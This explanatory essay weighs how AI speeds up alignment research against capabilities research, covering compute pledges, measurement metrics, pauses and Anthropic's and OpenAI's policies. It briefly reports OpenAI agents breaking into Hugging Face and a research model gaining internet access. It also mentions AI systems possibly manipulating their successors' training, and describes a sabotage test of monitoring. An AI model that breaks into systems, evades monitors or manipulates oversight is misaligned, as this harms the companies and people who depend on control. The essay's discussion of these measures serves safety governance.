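This works only if safety researchers can use the extra computing power. In the earlier example, even unlimited AI labour would raise the speedup in alignment research only from 2.3 to 2.5. More computing power helps most with experiments that need a lot of it and work that a program can score, and least with the work that depends on judgement, where alignment research is likely to lag furthest behind.

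Executives can reallocate computing power without anyone else's agreement. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI shifted resources towards safety when it slowed its frontier training in August 2026. But chips are scarce, and computing power reserved for safety can't serve customers. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by September, demand for OpenAI's Astra model was so high that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan.

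A public pledge is meant to protect the safety team's share from this pressure. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% to its Superalignment team failed to do this. It was also weakly worded, because it didn't cover computing power the company secured later. If a company's supply grew 2.5-fold each year, a team that received a fifth of the original supply every year would have only 1.3% of the total by the fourth year. A stronger pledge would cover a share of current computing power, let an outsider check the accounts, and define safety work. Without a definition, a company could count research it needed for its products anyway, such as stopping coding agents from cheating.

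### Early access and chosen abilities

A company could also let its safety researchers use each new model before its capabilities researchers do. Suppose a new model raises the speedup in alignment research from 2.3 to 4.2, and in capabilities research from 6.9 to 10.3. If only the alignment researchers had it for the first three months, they would get extra work done that would take almost six months without AI. The company would forgo capabilities work that would take about ten months without AI, but it could make up that work in about one month with the new model. A one-month delay is fairly small, though a company in a close race might still refuse to accept it.

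Early access has its own risk, because people know least about a model when it is new. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that AI systems used heavily inside AI companies could have the opportunity to manipulate how their successors are trained and the evidence about their safety. A safety team with early access would be giving a barely tested model that opportunity. The team could reduce the risk by first using the model for work that people can check thoroughly.

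Companies, charities and governments could also choose helpful AI abilities and speed up their development, as Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt proposed in 2025. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* gives the example of AI that forecasts when and how malicious actors might attack, which would help people manage the danger from AI that makes biological weapons easier to build. If forecasting is easier to automate than weapons work, faster AI research would leave people better defended at each level of danger.

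This approach is cheap because an outside group could collect training data or build test tasks for a helpful ability without training a frontier model. But many helpful abilities also have harmful uses. An AI system that finds software flaws helps both the people who fix them and the people who exploit them, so the benefit depends on whether defenders can use it first.

### Measuring safety progress against capabilities progress

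To know whether these measures are working, a company has to compare how much AI helps safety research with how much it helps capabilities research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes 14 metrics for tracking how much of AI research is automated and what effects this has. It notes that there is little data on whether safety teams benefit from AI as much as other teams do.

It recommends that companies start with two fairly easy comparisons. They can test AI systems on tasks from safety and capabilities research and see which scores improve faster. They can also survey safety and pre-training teams about how much time AI saves them. Neither method is precise, because current tests mostly cover software engineering and people often misjudge their own productivity. A controlled trial comparing people, AI systems and mixed teams on the same tasks would be better, but skilled participants are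 expensive.

Several of the other metrics concern the oversight gap, the difference between how much checking AI research needs and how much it gets. For example, a company could tell an AI system to sabotage experiments in a sealed-off copy of its research environment, then count how often its monitoring detected the sabotage. It could also review a random sample of AI-written code and analyses to see how many had defects and how long people took to find them.

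That second metric comes close to measuring the undetected errors that worry Bowkis and colleagues. It works better for code than for research papers, because reasonable people can disagree about what counts as a defect in a paper, and some defects are discovered only years later. A safety team that published twice as many papers with AI's help might therefore seem twice as productive, even if most of the extra papers were wrong.

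Anthropic has published some of the data needed to compare safety and capabilities research. The eightfold rise it reported in code per engineer is an average, so it doesn't show whether safety teams gained more or less than others. In the poll Leike described, the company's alignment managers estimated how many staff they would give up to keep their AI tools. Asking capabilities managers the same question would take little effort and allow a rough comparison. Data on how Anthropic divides its computing power would also help, but the company dropped a check of this that METR had planned.

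Companies may not want to reveal such figures to competitors. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* therefore suggests that governments set up confidential reporting and perhaps release only industry-wide totals. Outside researchers could also estimate headcounts and the use of computing power from public sources. But the information would make no difference unless somebody had to act on it. A company could, for instance, commit to moving computing power to safety whenever its safety teams reported much smaller gains than its other teams in two consecutive surveys.

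### Carlsmith's case for restraint

If safety research still can't keep up, the remaining option is capability restraint, which means slowing, limiting or pausing the development of more capable AI. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was giving his own views, argues in his March 2026 essay that people should at least make sure they can do this.

Safety work takes time even when AI does most of it, and without restraint there may not be enough time. Someone who accepts that this is a realistic possibility but rules out restraint is in effect saying "our plan is to die" in those cases. Carlsmith thinks a wiser and better-coordinated civilisation would probably use a lot of restraint as it approached very powerful AI. He puts particular weight on "building the brakes", so that people can slow down if they get stronger evidence that they need to.

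He is much less sure that restraint would work well in practice. Restraint would delay the benefits of safe superintelligence. International restraint could concentrate power or give authoritarian governments an advantage. A badly run effort could provoke a backlash without making anyone safer. Progress could also build up during a pause and then reach a society that hadn't had time to adapt to it.

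### Whether a pause would be wasted

A pause in capabilities research gives alignment research time to catch up, and AI help with alignment can shorten the time needed. This answers the common objection that a pause achieves nothing if alignment research doesn't advance while it lasts. In the example where AI makes capabilities research 6.9 times faster and alignment research 2.3 times faster, alignment research is 4.6 years behind after a year at full speed. If capabilities research then stopped and alignment research continued at 2.3 times its old pace, it would catch up in two years. Without AI help, alignment research would be 5.9 years behind and need 5.9 years to catch up. Combining AI help with alignment and restraint on capabilities is therefore worth more than doing either alone. Slowing capabilities research to 2.3 times its old pace would keep the gap from growing, so a full stop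 isn't always necessary.

These figures assume that more time produces additional sound research. If the remaining problems need ideas that neither people nor current AI systems can find, two more years may not help much, especially as AI help would stop improving while capabilities were held back. The objection is stronger if progress on alignment depends on a conceptual breakthrough than if there are many useful experiments that nobody has had time to run.

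How governments design a pause also affects whether researchers can use the time. Carlsmith distinguishes "red-lighting", which halts progress, from "green-lighting", which approves further steps once they are safe enough. An agreement that only halts progress is easier to design, but making good use of the halt would require allowing alignment research, and ending the halt would require somebody to judge whether the next step was safe. Carlsmith expects countries to find it hard to do this together without sharing algorithms and other secrets. They could put these questions off if they could stop AI progress everywhere for a long time, but otherwise the questions might soon become urgent.

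### Pausing algorithmic progress until it is secure

Governments have a good way to restrain computing power, because frontier AI needs enormous numbers of chips from a very specific supply chain. Carlsmith thinks research on better algorithms, which is difficult to monitor, would be much harder to restrain. As algorithms improve, any computing power that escapes the restrictions also becomes more dangerous.

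Suppose an agreement freezes the largest training runs, but a secret project keeps 1% of the computing power used to train today's best models. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year and the project has access to the best of them, it could match today's models in a little over four years, or in about two if algorithms become nine times as efficient each year. A limit on chips alone therefore delays such a project less when AI is speeding up algorithmic research.

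Christiano wants a pause on algorithmic progress until companies can protect their models' weights and research secrets. In his November 2026 interview with Patel, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down. If China could steal a superintelligence during an intelligence explosion, companies could no longer slow down, even if they saw their own models going wrong. He also doubts that companies' risk assessment and governance are mature enough to notice trouble and respond properly.

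A pause of this kind would be useful even if alignment research made no progress, because its purpose is to make a later pause possible. It could still be long, since Anthropic's policy calls for "moonshot" research projects on how to keep out the world's best-resourced attackers, which suggests that nobody yet knows how. During the pause, the companies would give up one of their main sources of better models. They would also have trouble confirming that rivals had stopped, for the same reason that governments would.

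### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

Anthropic has defined a point at which AI's contribution to AI research calls for stronger precautions. Under Anthropic's policy, in the version that took effect in July 2026, the company can reach this threshold in two ways. Its models could become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Or there could be a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, which has three conditions:

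1. Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research. The rate must also be twice the fastest it has seen without them over at least three generations of models.
2. Automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more chips.
3. If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

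Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' worth of progress in one year. Suppose computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so that effective scale grows ninefold. At double the rate, effective scale would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year.

According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic told US regulators on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Cotra had already concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic was past the threshold. Acting on forecasts makes sense, since Anthropic has admitted that it once noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards, but it did not give the forecasts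 behind its claim, so outsiders can't check them.

Once Anthropic passes the threshold, it plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. It also plans systematic alignment assessments and better security. If its public risk report leaves out information that outside safety researchers would need, Anthropic must show a nearly complete version to at least one independent reviewer and ask for public comments within 30 days.

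Crossing the threshold doesn't by itself require Anthropic to slow down. Its policy commits it to delay in two situations. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have an equally capable model, and this commitment lasts only as long as its lead. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety, and Anthropic has not yet matched them. If a careless rival is close behind, neither commitment applies, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too.

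In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to reduce the risks from its models to acceptable levels whatever other companies did. It abandoned that approach in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that this broke promises people had relied on in important decisions. Anthropic's reasoning may be correct, but the change shows that a company can rewrite a voluntary limit before reaching it.

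### OpenAI's pauses

In early August 2026, OpenAI slowed the development of its model Astra because it could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber capabilities, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the evidence about Astra and an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company planned to secure its research environments, expand its monitoring of models' reasoning and advance its alignment research. It had released Astra by 11 September.

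OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training runs now have no live internet access, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. During the pause, the company published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to document a frontier training run's safety before continuing it.

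These pauses show that a leading company can stop expensive work and restart it. But they were short, and their best-documented results are control measures, meaning better ways to contain and monitor models. Engineers can put those in place within weeks, whereas alignment research in the example above needed a two-year pause to make up for one year at full speed.

### Competition between companies and countries

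A company that pauses alone can't safely gain much more time than its lead over its rivals. If it had a four-month lead and its alignment work went 2.3 times as fast as before, it would do about nine months' worth of alignment work at the old pace before a rival caught up. The pause might not make the world any safer if that rival was less careful.

Both companies have therefore raised the idea of coordinating with rivals. In June 2026 Anthropic urged AI developers, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models begin building their own successors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*). In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, talked to staff about possibly arranging a voluntary pause with rival companies, though Siddiqui notes that getting them to agree may be difficult.

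Governments could enforce a pause that companies wouldn't agree to, but governments are competing too. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, says that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. Carlsmith is fairly pessimistic about both domestic regulation and international agreements, though less so about domestic regulation. He thinks political will could change dramatically as AI begins to transform the world.

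OpenAI's November proposal would limit how far superintelligence can exceed human abilities, and the limits would change over time. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before going beyond each capability threshold. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. The proposal doesn't specify the first threshold or what evidence developers would need to pass it, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

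OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as one way to set thresholds. A program can calculate it, so developers could largely agree on when a model had reached a given score. The first safety check would assess how well people can monitor the model, and experts could disagree about whether the model had passed. Companies could therefore accept the same threshold and still disagree about whether anyone had to stop on reaching it.
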